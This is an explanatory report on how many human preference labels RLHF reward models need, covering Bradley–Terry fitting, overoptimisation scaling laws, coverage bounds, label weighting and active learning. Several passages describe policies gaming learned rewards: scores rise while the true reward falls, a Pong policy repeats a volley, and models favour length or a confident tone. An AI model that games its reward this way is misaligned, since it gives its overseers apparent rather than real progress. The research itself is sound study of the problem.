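# How many human labels reward learning needs, and what can stand in for them

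## What does a reward model learn from a human comparison?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but chores like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no score, so somebody has to supply the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that a programmer can write a formula for these two chores based on the robot's sensor readings, but the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what anybody wanted.

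People can usually tell which of two attempts at a task went better, even if they could never write a formula for scoring them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. People compare pieces of behaviour two at a time, and a neural network called the reward model learns from their choices to score any behaviour. The system being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce behaviour that scores well. Each question put to a person is a query, and the person's answer is a human label.

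A reward model already reduces the number of human labels needed. A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, more than people can grade. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a form of semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The labelled behaviour trains the reward model, and the policy practises on everything else.

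### The loop, for a robot and for a language model

One example is Hopper, a simulated robot that moves by hopping. At first, the policy makes it flail. Software cuts its movements into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person clicks on the better clip, "tie" or "can't tell". If they choose "can't tell", the software discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. The reward model then adjusts its scores to fit all the answers so far, the policy trains on the new scores, and its changed behaviour supplies new clips. These steps run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while a person decides.

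For a language model, the behaviour is text, so the person sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train the language model on examples of questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, usually starting from a copy of the language model. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

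That last step normally subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. Engineers measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this basic recipe, people make the comparisons before reinforcement learning starts, so the reward model has to score text that didn't exist when the labels were collected.

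RLHF is now only part of this stage of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly reward the model for passing the check and need no reward model. Lambert says comparisons are used for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A shortage of human labels is a problem in these areas because no automatic check can replace the missing labels.

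### From a choice to a score

A comparison yields no number. Nobody says that one response is worth 7.4, only that it beats the other. To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players: the difference between two scores gives the probability that one side wins. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

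$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

and when the person does choose A, the training loss for that label is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(A \text{ beats } B).$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B. The difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of about 0.73 that a person picks A. If the person does pick A, the loss is about 0.31. If the person picks B, which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. Training adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the total loss, which here means widening the gap between the scores in the first case and narrowing or reversing it in the second. If the scores had been 5 and 1, the model would have predicted A with probability 0.98, and the loss after a vote for A would have been only 0.02, which is why labels that confirm a confident prediction change the reward model very little.

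Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73 and the same loss. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show which response is better.

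The robot example needs a further step because each clip contains between 15 and 60 moments, and the person gives one verdict on all of them. Christiano and colleagues had the reward model score each moment, added up the scores for each clip, and put the two sums into the formula. The verdict doesn't identify which moment decided the comparison, so the model has to learn that from many clips that overlap in some respects and differ in others.

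People also misclick. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes on close calls, but its error rate shrinks towards zero as the gap between the scores grows, while the rate of careless mistakes does not. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 above to about 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95. No such correction helps when people agree on the wrong thing. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that labellers may reward a confident tone even in a wrong answer, and that two reasonable people may disagree because of their instructions, their culture or the time they had. The reward model fits the choices these people made under these conditions.

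### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to find out how few labels would be enough. They picked tasks that already had a known reward, hid that reward from the policy, and used it only to score the result. The known reward serves as the gold reward, the standard against which researchers check the learned one. It also allowed a second experiment, in which a program answered the queries by adding up the gold reward in each clip and choosing the clip with the higher total. These answers, called simulated labels, are instant, free and always correct.

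On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers collected 700 human labels per task and compared them with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated ones. With 700 labels, the policy nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, it slightly outperformed the policy trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for the moves that usually lead up to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did better than the program. This was apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which was a useful hint.

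Seven Atari video games were harder to learn and took 5,500 human labels each. In most of the games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated labels (40% fewer than 5,500) were enough to match or approach training on the true reward. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy did better than the one trained on the true reward.

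The 40% figure is rough because it comes only from Atari, and each human-label curve shows a single run, while the simulated curves average three. The explanations Christiano and colleagues offer are more useful than the number: people make errors, different contractors judge differently, and they work at uneven rates, so labels concentrate on some stretches of behaviour and miss others. Simulated labels have none of these faults. Much of the later research measures its savings with simulated labels, but halving the number of those labels doesn't establish that a method would halve the number needed from human contractors.

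The same team also trained behaviour that had no existing reward. Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, so Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion no longer held once RLHF was applied to language models. Lambert puts the data budgets for serious RLHF on the order of $100,000 to $1 million, more than open research groups could afford.

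### Who, or what, answers the query

When a contractor watches two clips of Pong and picks the better one, the result is a human label. A program with access to the game's score can produce a simulated label by adding up the points in each clip, but only in an experiment where somebody already knows the right reward. A pseudo-label comes either from the reward model in training, when its scores for the two clips are far enough apart, or from a rule that derives the answer from comparisons people have already made. For an AI label, the developers describe the clips to another model, typically a large language model with written instructions for judging, and use its answer.

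Simulated labels are correct by construction. A pseudo-label can train the reward model on its own mistake, so *LEASE* (2024), which uses pseudo-labels, screens them first. Its theory shows that the bound on the reward model's error rises with the share of wrong pseudo-labels. An AI label reflects the preferences of the model that gave it.

The meaning of "synthetic" varies between sources. Christiano and colleagues use it for simulated labels. *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022) sorts preferences into "synthetic", "human" and "generalised". A program extends the generalised preferences from a smaller set of human labels, so they are what this report calls pseudo-labels. Lambert's chapter on synthetic data covers AI feedback. "Synthetic labels matched human labels" can therefore mean either that a perfect simulated judge did no better than people or that a language model did no worse.

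In a method described as needing no extra human intervention, the number of human answers stays fixed or falls, and computation supplies the rest of the training signal. The method still depends on people who gave the original labels, chose the rule that extends them to other comparisons, or wrote the judge's instructions. An error in any of these affects many more comparisons than one careless answer would.

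Signals that people leave in ordinary use fall between human labels and substitutes for them. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked no one for labels and instead used what users typed after each response in a large public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82% carried no explicit verdict, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A language model turned these human opinions into labels by sorting the follow-ups by apparent satisfaction, and filtering left 186,000 training examples. On RewardBench, a standard test, the larger of the resulting reward models picked the better response 86.0% of the time. That was lower than seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison, but it beat all eight on a test set built to catch reward models that are misled by style and length. Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous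 request, so someone evidently still has to decide what the feedback means. Correcting the labels for just 572 of those complaints raised the smaller model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%, but cut its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

### Many rewards fit the same labels

To see the effect of having too few labels, suppose that in every labelled pair the winning response was one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the loser. Here are three rewards that a network might learn from those pairs, and how each would score a new pair with one accurate, short response and one inaccurate, long response.

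| Learned reward | Score gap on labelled pairs | Loss per label | Gap on the new pair | Winner of the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | accurate, short |
| length | 1 | 0.31 | −1 | inaccurate, long |
| 3 × accuracy − 2 × length | 1 | 0.31 | 5 | accurate, short |

The labels fit these rewards equally well, and labels on ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. One label on the new pair would rule out the reward for length. Every attempt to save on labels faces this trade-off, because a small set of answers is consistent with many rewards that agree on the behaviour people judged but differ on other behaviour.

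When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human labels for Pong at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only half of the game's objective. In those cases, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

Reward generalisation is how well a learned reward ranks behaviour unlike the behaviour that people labelled. Researchers usually measure something narrower called held-out accuracy, which is the share of comparisons kept out of training on which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a formula for it that counts a tie as half. But comparisons held out from the same batch resemble the training data, and a policy optimised against the reward soon produces text that resembles neither. *From Approximation to Emergence*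 (2026) therefore defines a generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs. Training hard against a reward with a wide gap leads to overoptimisation, where the learned score rises but the gold reward does not, so checking whether a reward is faithful takes more than held-out accuracy.

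Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models can differ when they are trained on the same labels. They trained the same language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed. That gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all trained on the same data. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was similar. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 new responses to the same prompt. Two reward models made from different copies chose different responses more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue, at every size. Some of that disagreement could be harmless, because 16 candidates may include near-ties. However, reward models from other copies also gave the chosen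 response a markedly lower score than the model that chose it did, and agreement fell further once a policy had trained on one model's scores.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found a similar spread with about 50,000 comparisons. Ten reward models scored the same good responses with a median variance above 3, or a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 2-point lead raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%. Constant shifts between models cannot explain all of the spread, because the gap between the better and the worse response also varied. The ten models were small output layers on one shared, frozen network, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much fully separate models would differ.

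Where human labels leave a reward model's scores open, the scores depend partly on the language model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model that started from Google's Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, and the one that started from Meta's Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" highest. The team then trained its own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings, using 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data narrowed the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Gemma and Llama models close together on this one dimension of value. Reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after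 100,000 comparisons. One-word answers are a narrow test, and other values may need more or fewer comparisons.

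## How much does each further label improve the learned reward?

Each extra label can rule out some of the rewards that fit the earlier ones, so a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons should be safer to optimise against than one trained on 1,000. Measuring the difference requires training many reward models on different amounts of data, optimising against each to different degrees, and checking the results against what people prefer. Few researchers could afford to do that with human labellers, so most of the evidence comes from simulated labels.

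### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI designed the experiment that later work still follows. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The team kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

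They optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. A larger n optimises the learned reward more strongly and moves the output further from what the language model normally writes. This shift, measured by KL divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000.

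As the optimisation grew stronger, the learned score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole. The pothole's gold score of 0.55 was higher than that of the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so the gold reward in these experiments evidently differs from human judgement. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall in gold reward appears only in averages over many prompts.

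Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the averages. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration. The gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and it is back to zero when the divergence reaches 25. If β doubles to 0.4, the peak gain halves and comes much earlier, at a divergence of about 1.6. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

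Gao and colleagues trace the shortfall to two kinds of error. The first is noise in the reward model's scores. Picking the highest score favors responses whose scores were raised by noise, so the gold reward climbs more slowly than the learned score. The simplest kind of noise would never make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, errors on unfamiliar text, where a reward model may, for example, keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

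### What more data changed in 2022

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. The average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, compared with about 0.693 (ln 2) for a model that gives every pair even odds.

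The small datasets also meant fewer training steps, which might have explained the poor results. To check, Gao and colleagues trained for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss barely changed, ending at 0.684, and the gold reward did not change, so in this setting repeating old labels could not replace collecting new ones.

Above the minimum amount of data, larger reward models generally improved faster as comparisons were added, but they did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted the second finding, so it may be specific to their set-up. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from a larger model or more labels. If so, developers could use more computing power instead of more labels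 to make reward models robust. But equal scores on held-out data do not reliably indicate equal robustness, as the disagreements among Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models showed.

The formulas did not show how much each label helps, because α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but followed no clear pattern as the amount of data changed.

### A ceiling set by the number of labels

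Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a formula for the missing part in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They reduce the problem to choosing from a large pool of responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how much the responses that suit different prompts overlap.

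An annotator compares M pairs from the pool, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. A policy then sees the answers and picks a relevant response. It starts from a policy that ignores reward, and it has a divergence budget K, the KL divergence by which it may depart from that starting point. Its gain Δ is the expected gold reward of its pick minus the average reward. For any policy of this kind,

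$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, and each term has its own proof.

The budget half starts from the policy that ignores reward, whose responses are no better than average. A new policy gains by shifting probability towards high-reward responses, and K limits the shift. A standard inequality from information theory limits t times the gain to K + t²σ²/2, for any positive number t. Dividing by t limits the gain itself to K/t + tσ²/2, which is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling this limit takes four times the divergence because high rewards are so rare in the tail of a bell curve.

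The label half counts the responses that people have judged. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM at most are relevant to a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, and picking an unlabelled one yields no gain on average. The policy can therefore do no better than if it knew the exact rewards of the relevant labelled responses and picked the best one. The best of m draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Here m is 1 + 2pM, where the extra 1 allows for a pick with zero gain. Since this calculation assumes perfect knowledge of the labelled responses, the limit holds however the reward model is trained and whether or not the labels contain mistakes.

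Here is the label half with σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The third column gives the budget at which the two halves are equal, and the last column gives the number of candidates at which best-of-n sampling reaches that budget.

| Comparisons M | Ceiling on the gain | Matching budget K | Best-of-n candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.87 | 4.11 | about 165 |
| 30,000 | 3.58 | 6.40 | about 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 | 8.70 | about 16,000 |

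Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 0.71, and the next 270,000 raise it by only 0.59. At 300,000, one more comparison raises the ceiling about 1/140 as much as it would at 3,000. Cutting 300,000 comparisons by 99%, to 3,000, lowers the ceiling by about 31%.

### Why fewer labels call for a smaller budget

With 3,000 comparisons in this example, a budget above 4.11 cannot raise the ceiling. Beyond that, a policy that moves further from its starting point gains nothing more from the human comparisons, but it can still find responses that the reward model scores too highly. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the budget K in step with log(pM). Under that rule, halving the number of labels lowers the budget by about 0.69.

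The theorem predicts that gold reward levels off under harder optimisation but does not fall. To show that policies can come near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward model, which scores each response at exactly its expected gold reward given the labels. Optimising harder against such a model never lowers the expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues saw a fall because real reward models are not ideal in this way. A developer can therefore use the formula to find where further optimisation stops being useful, but not how much damage it does.

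The same budget also allows different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same degree of optimisation or overoptimisation, so a value of K tuned on best-of-n would not carry over to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

How close can a policy get to the ceiling? Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the annotator takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair among them. That yields a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant response it can reach within its budget. If the annotator makes mistakes of the Bradley–Terry kind, the policy can rank each response by its share of wins instead, and the mistakes average out as the set grows. For very large M and K, the gain approaches

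$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

With p fixed, the ceiling is about 1.4 times this value for enormous datasets, and the gap is wider at realistic sizes. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the construction ranks 774 responses, of which fewer than eight are relevant to a typical prompt. The expression then gives a gain of about 2.02, while the ceiling is 4.17. The guarantee does not apply to 3,000 comparisons, because with this p it requires at least 80,000 comparisons. The ceilings in the table could therefore be well above what any method would achieve.

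The theorem's least realistic assumption is independence, which means that learning that one polite, accurate answer is good reveals nothing about another. A real reward model does generalise from labelled answers to unlabelled text. The number p stands in for all of this, but Aouad and colleagues call it stylised and do not measure it. The formula can therefore suggest the shape of the returns to labelling, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy. It also leaves out labelling schemes that choose later pairs based on earlier labels.

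### Testing the shape of the curve

To test the shape, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with newer and larger models. The gold reward came from a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers, and had a language model write 600 responses to each. Pairing these off gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each training run made a single pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

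They tested the results on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every reward model, they varied the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling and recorded the highest gold reward reached. They then compared how well different functions of M fit these peaks across ten dataset sizes, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, R² was 0.992 for the square root of log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for the square root of M, and 0.571 for M. The data clearly rule out the last two, but they do not distinguish between the first two at this size. When the labels contained random errors, log M fitted slightly better than the square root of log M, at 0.954 against 0.951. The predicted form, the square root of log M, had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger reward models trained on error-free labels.

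The two leading candidates both fit, and under either one later labels add very little, so the choice between them matters little in practice. Extending the data tenfold, from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million, would add about 30% of the improvement already gained between 600 and 300,000 under the square root of log M, and about 37% under log M. If the reward had grown with the square root of M, the same step would have added more than twice the whole earlier improvement.

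The pattern also held when random errors flipped about a third of the labels, with R² staying near 0.95 or above. It held too when the team reweighted the responses by their learned scores instead of picking the single best one. The predicted shape still fitted the averages even though the gold rewards for four prompts the team examined departed from a bell curve.

The experiment's design limits how well the curve can guide a labelling budget. None of the labels came from people, and the noise was independent from one label to the next, unlike the errors that human labellers share. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and the training of actual policies to future work. They also located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer working with real people does not have.

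The smallest dataset is also unusual. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the reward model with 600 labels was trained for exactly one step, on only two prompts. More passes over so few labels might have improved it, although repetition made no difference in 2022. The fit is close from 600 comparisons upwards, which makes a minimum like the one Gao and colleagues reported near 2,000 unlikely here, possibly because the starting models are newer.

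### Which comparisons people make

In that experiment, the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the number of labels and their variety grew together. Collecting all 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts would probably give a much worse result. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a theory in which the number of labels and their variety appear as separate terms.

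They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of q known features, and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The unknown weights are what the labels have to reveal. For a cautious policy, described below, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$C\sqrt{\frac{q+\ln(1/\delta)}{M}}\ \times\ \left\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^*-v)\right\rVert$$

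where C depends on the range of the rewards. The first factor shrinks as the number of comparisons M grows. The second measures coverage. The vector φ* holds the average features of the best responses, v holds the features of some reference response, and the matrix Σ records how much the compared pairs differed in each feature. If people compared many pairs that differ in the ways that set the best responses apart, the coverage factor is small. If they hardly ever did, it can be large enough to cancel the benefit of a huge M.

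A small example from the paper shows how badly the usual method can fail. It uses four responses and two features, X and Y. X lowers a response's reward by 1, and Y raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Has X | Has Y | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B many times, but B with C only once. The comparisons of A with B show the value of Y, because the two responses differ only in Y. Only the single comparison of B with C gives information about X. Response C is better, but under the Bradley–Terry model a person will still pick B about 27% of the time. When that happens, the best-fitting reward gives X a positive value, so A scores higher than D. A policy based on these scores then chooses A or B and loses at least 1 point of true reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays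 above 0.1 no matter how many times people compare A with B.

The cautious policy uses the same labels and best-fitting reward, but it ranks responses by their lowest plausible score given the data. In effect, it subtracts a penalty from each response's score, and the penalty is larger when fewer comparisons bear on that response's features. A and B both have X, so their penalty stays large however often people compare them with each other. D's score depends only on Y, which the labels measure well. The cautious policy therefore settles on D as the data grow, and its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√M. When Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the cautious policy's loss vanished but the plain policy's did not.

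The guarantee is less firm for real language models because it assumes that the features are fixed and known, whereas a neural network learns its own. For rewards that are not weighted sums, the paper's error bound contains a term that does not go to zero however many labels there are.

Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF as a rough form of caution, because it keeps the policy near text that the training data cover. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. The penalty may have helped no more than early stopping because it discourages all departures from the starting policy equally, even those into regions with plenty of human labels.

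Another remedy is to collect labels on the policy's new outputs, retrain the reward model, and continue training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold reward, as long as α and β stay the same from round to round. They did not test this, and the estimate must fail when the rounds become very short. They link β to unfamiliar text, so the gain comes from labeling the kind of text the policy now writes. Gold reward would still rise more slowly because of the effect they attribute to noise.

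Labellers can also give more information per prompt by ranking several responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and developers often train on these as if the labeller had made each one separately. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of large datasets. In their simulations, the advantage was greater for rankings of nine responses than for four. However, research they cite recommends asking people to rank no more than seven options.

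### Better labels or more of them

So far, every label has counted equally. Real collections mix labels from careful experts and hurried volunteers, and bots cast some of the votes on public websites. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn how much weight to give each comparison during training. Their method needs a small target set of trusted comparisons from the area where the reward model has to work well.

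Every training comparison starts with a weight of 1, which multiplies its loss. The reward model trains for a while on the weighted data. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the target set, by tracing its effect back through the training steps. It raises the weights whose increase would have reduced that loss, lowers those whose increase would have raised it, and repeats the process over several training runs.

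The largest gain came when the training labels were poorly matched to the task. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena and tested it on mathematics, science and coding. The test labels came from annotators with relevant training or from checks of whether an answer was correct. When all the training comparisons had equal weight, the test loss was 0.6631, close to the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair even odds. With learned weights, it fell to 0.5572. The human labels were the same in both cases, so equal weighting had left much of their information about these subjects unused. The improvement required 6,796 trusted comparisons for the target set, and the test used a separate 6,796.

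Discarding the labels that seemed less useful worked much less well. Driss and colleagues tried three existing methods for estimating how much each training comparison helps on the target set, and kept only the top-scoring comparisons. When they kept 90%, the test loss was between 0.619 and 0.643. When they kept 10%, repeating these pairs to keep the length of training the same, the loss rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than giving even odds. In the sample selected by one method, the shorter response won 81% of the time, compared with 40% in the full collection. The reward model may have learned to score responses by length, but the researchers did not establish that this caused the failure.

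Weighting also limited the harm from bad data. The team added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results. These votes hurt ordinary training most when human labels were scarce, and learned weights undid the harm in almost all cases. The weights on the flagged votes drifted down during training, although nothing in the method identified them as suspect.

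AI labels gave a similar result. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the Arena pairs and agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. When all labels had equal weight, adding 110,000 of these AI labels to 45,000 human ones produced a worse reward model than the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. More labels from a weaker source can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether training learns which ones to weight more heavily.

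The method depends heavily on the target set. In some runs, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones overfitted the target set and raised the loss. Any bias in the trusted labels would affect the weights of the whole collection. Driss and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models, so the lower loss is evidence of better predictions on held-out comparisons but not a direct test of overoptimisation.

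They did test how best to use a limited supply of expert labels. Starting with 33,000 Arena comparisons, they tried three ways of using the available mathematics, science and coding comparisons: using all of them for ordinary training, using all of them as the target set, and setting aside 250 as the target set while training on the rest. The third gave the lowest test loss at every budget they tried, so those 250 comparisons were more useful for deciding which other labels to trust than as additional training data.

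## Can better-chosen questions do the work of more labels?

The scaling experiments described so far didn't use the reward model's predictions to choose pairs, so some labels probably went to comparisons the model would have got right anyway. Active learning uses the current reward model to choose which pair a person labels next. A thousand labels on well-chosen pairs might narrow down the reward as much as ten thousand on random pairs.

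### Where the estimates disagree

A single reward model gives one probability per pair, and a prediction of 0.5 is ambiguous. The two responses may be equally good, so that a person's choice between them would be nearly random. Or the existing labels may provide little information about this pair, in which case a new label could teach the model a lot. To distinguish these cases, researchers train an ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points, and look at how much their predictions differ.

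Here are three pairs of responses, with three reward models each estimating the chance that a person prefers the first response.

| Estimates | Mean | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 bits |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for the second pair is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3. Only this pair is worth asking the person about. If the three models start out equally credible and the person picks the first response, Bayes' rule changes the models' weights from a third each to 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5. The same answer on either of the other pairs would leave the weights unchanged.

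The last column measures the same thing in another way. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, choose the query whose answer has the highest mutual information with the unknown reward. With H(p) for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event of probability p, measured in bits, that is

$$H(\text{mean of the estimates}) - \text{mean of } H(\text{each estimate})$$

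For the second pair, this is 1 − 0.646. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is overall, and the second is how unpredictable it would be if the right reward were known. Subtracting the second term removes the unpredictability that is due to chance.

Neither measure can detect a mistake that every model in the ensemble makes. If the labels so far have trained all three models to reward length, they will all score the longer response higher, and the software will not request a human label for that pair.

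### One round of *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

The largest reported saving comes from a team at Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters in short rounds:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. A hundred small networks, called heads, each predict the winner of every pair. For each prompt, the software selects the pair on which the 100 predictions have the highest variance.
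3. A simulated human chooses between the two responses in each selected pair, which yields 64 labels.
4. The reward model and the heads train on those labels.
5. The policy trains on the updated scores, first with the same 64 prompts and then with 64 others that receive no label. It then writes the responses for the next round.

Training a hundred separate reward models of this size would take far too much compute, so the heads share one language model and add well under 5% to its parameters. Each head sums the outputs of a fixed random network and a trainable one. The random networks make the heads disagree at first, and training brings their predictions closer where the labels are relevant.

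For one prompt, the task was to say whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a person's choice between those would provide almost no information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet been trained, so even random networks produced higher variance for the pair that differed in meaning.

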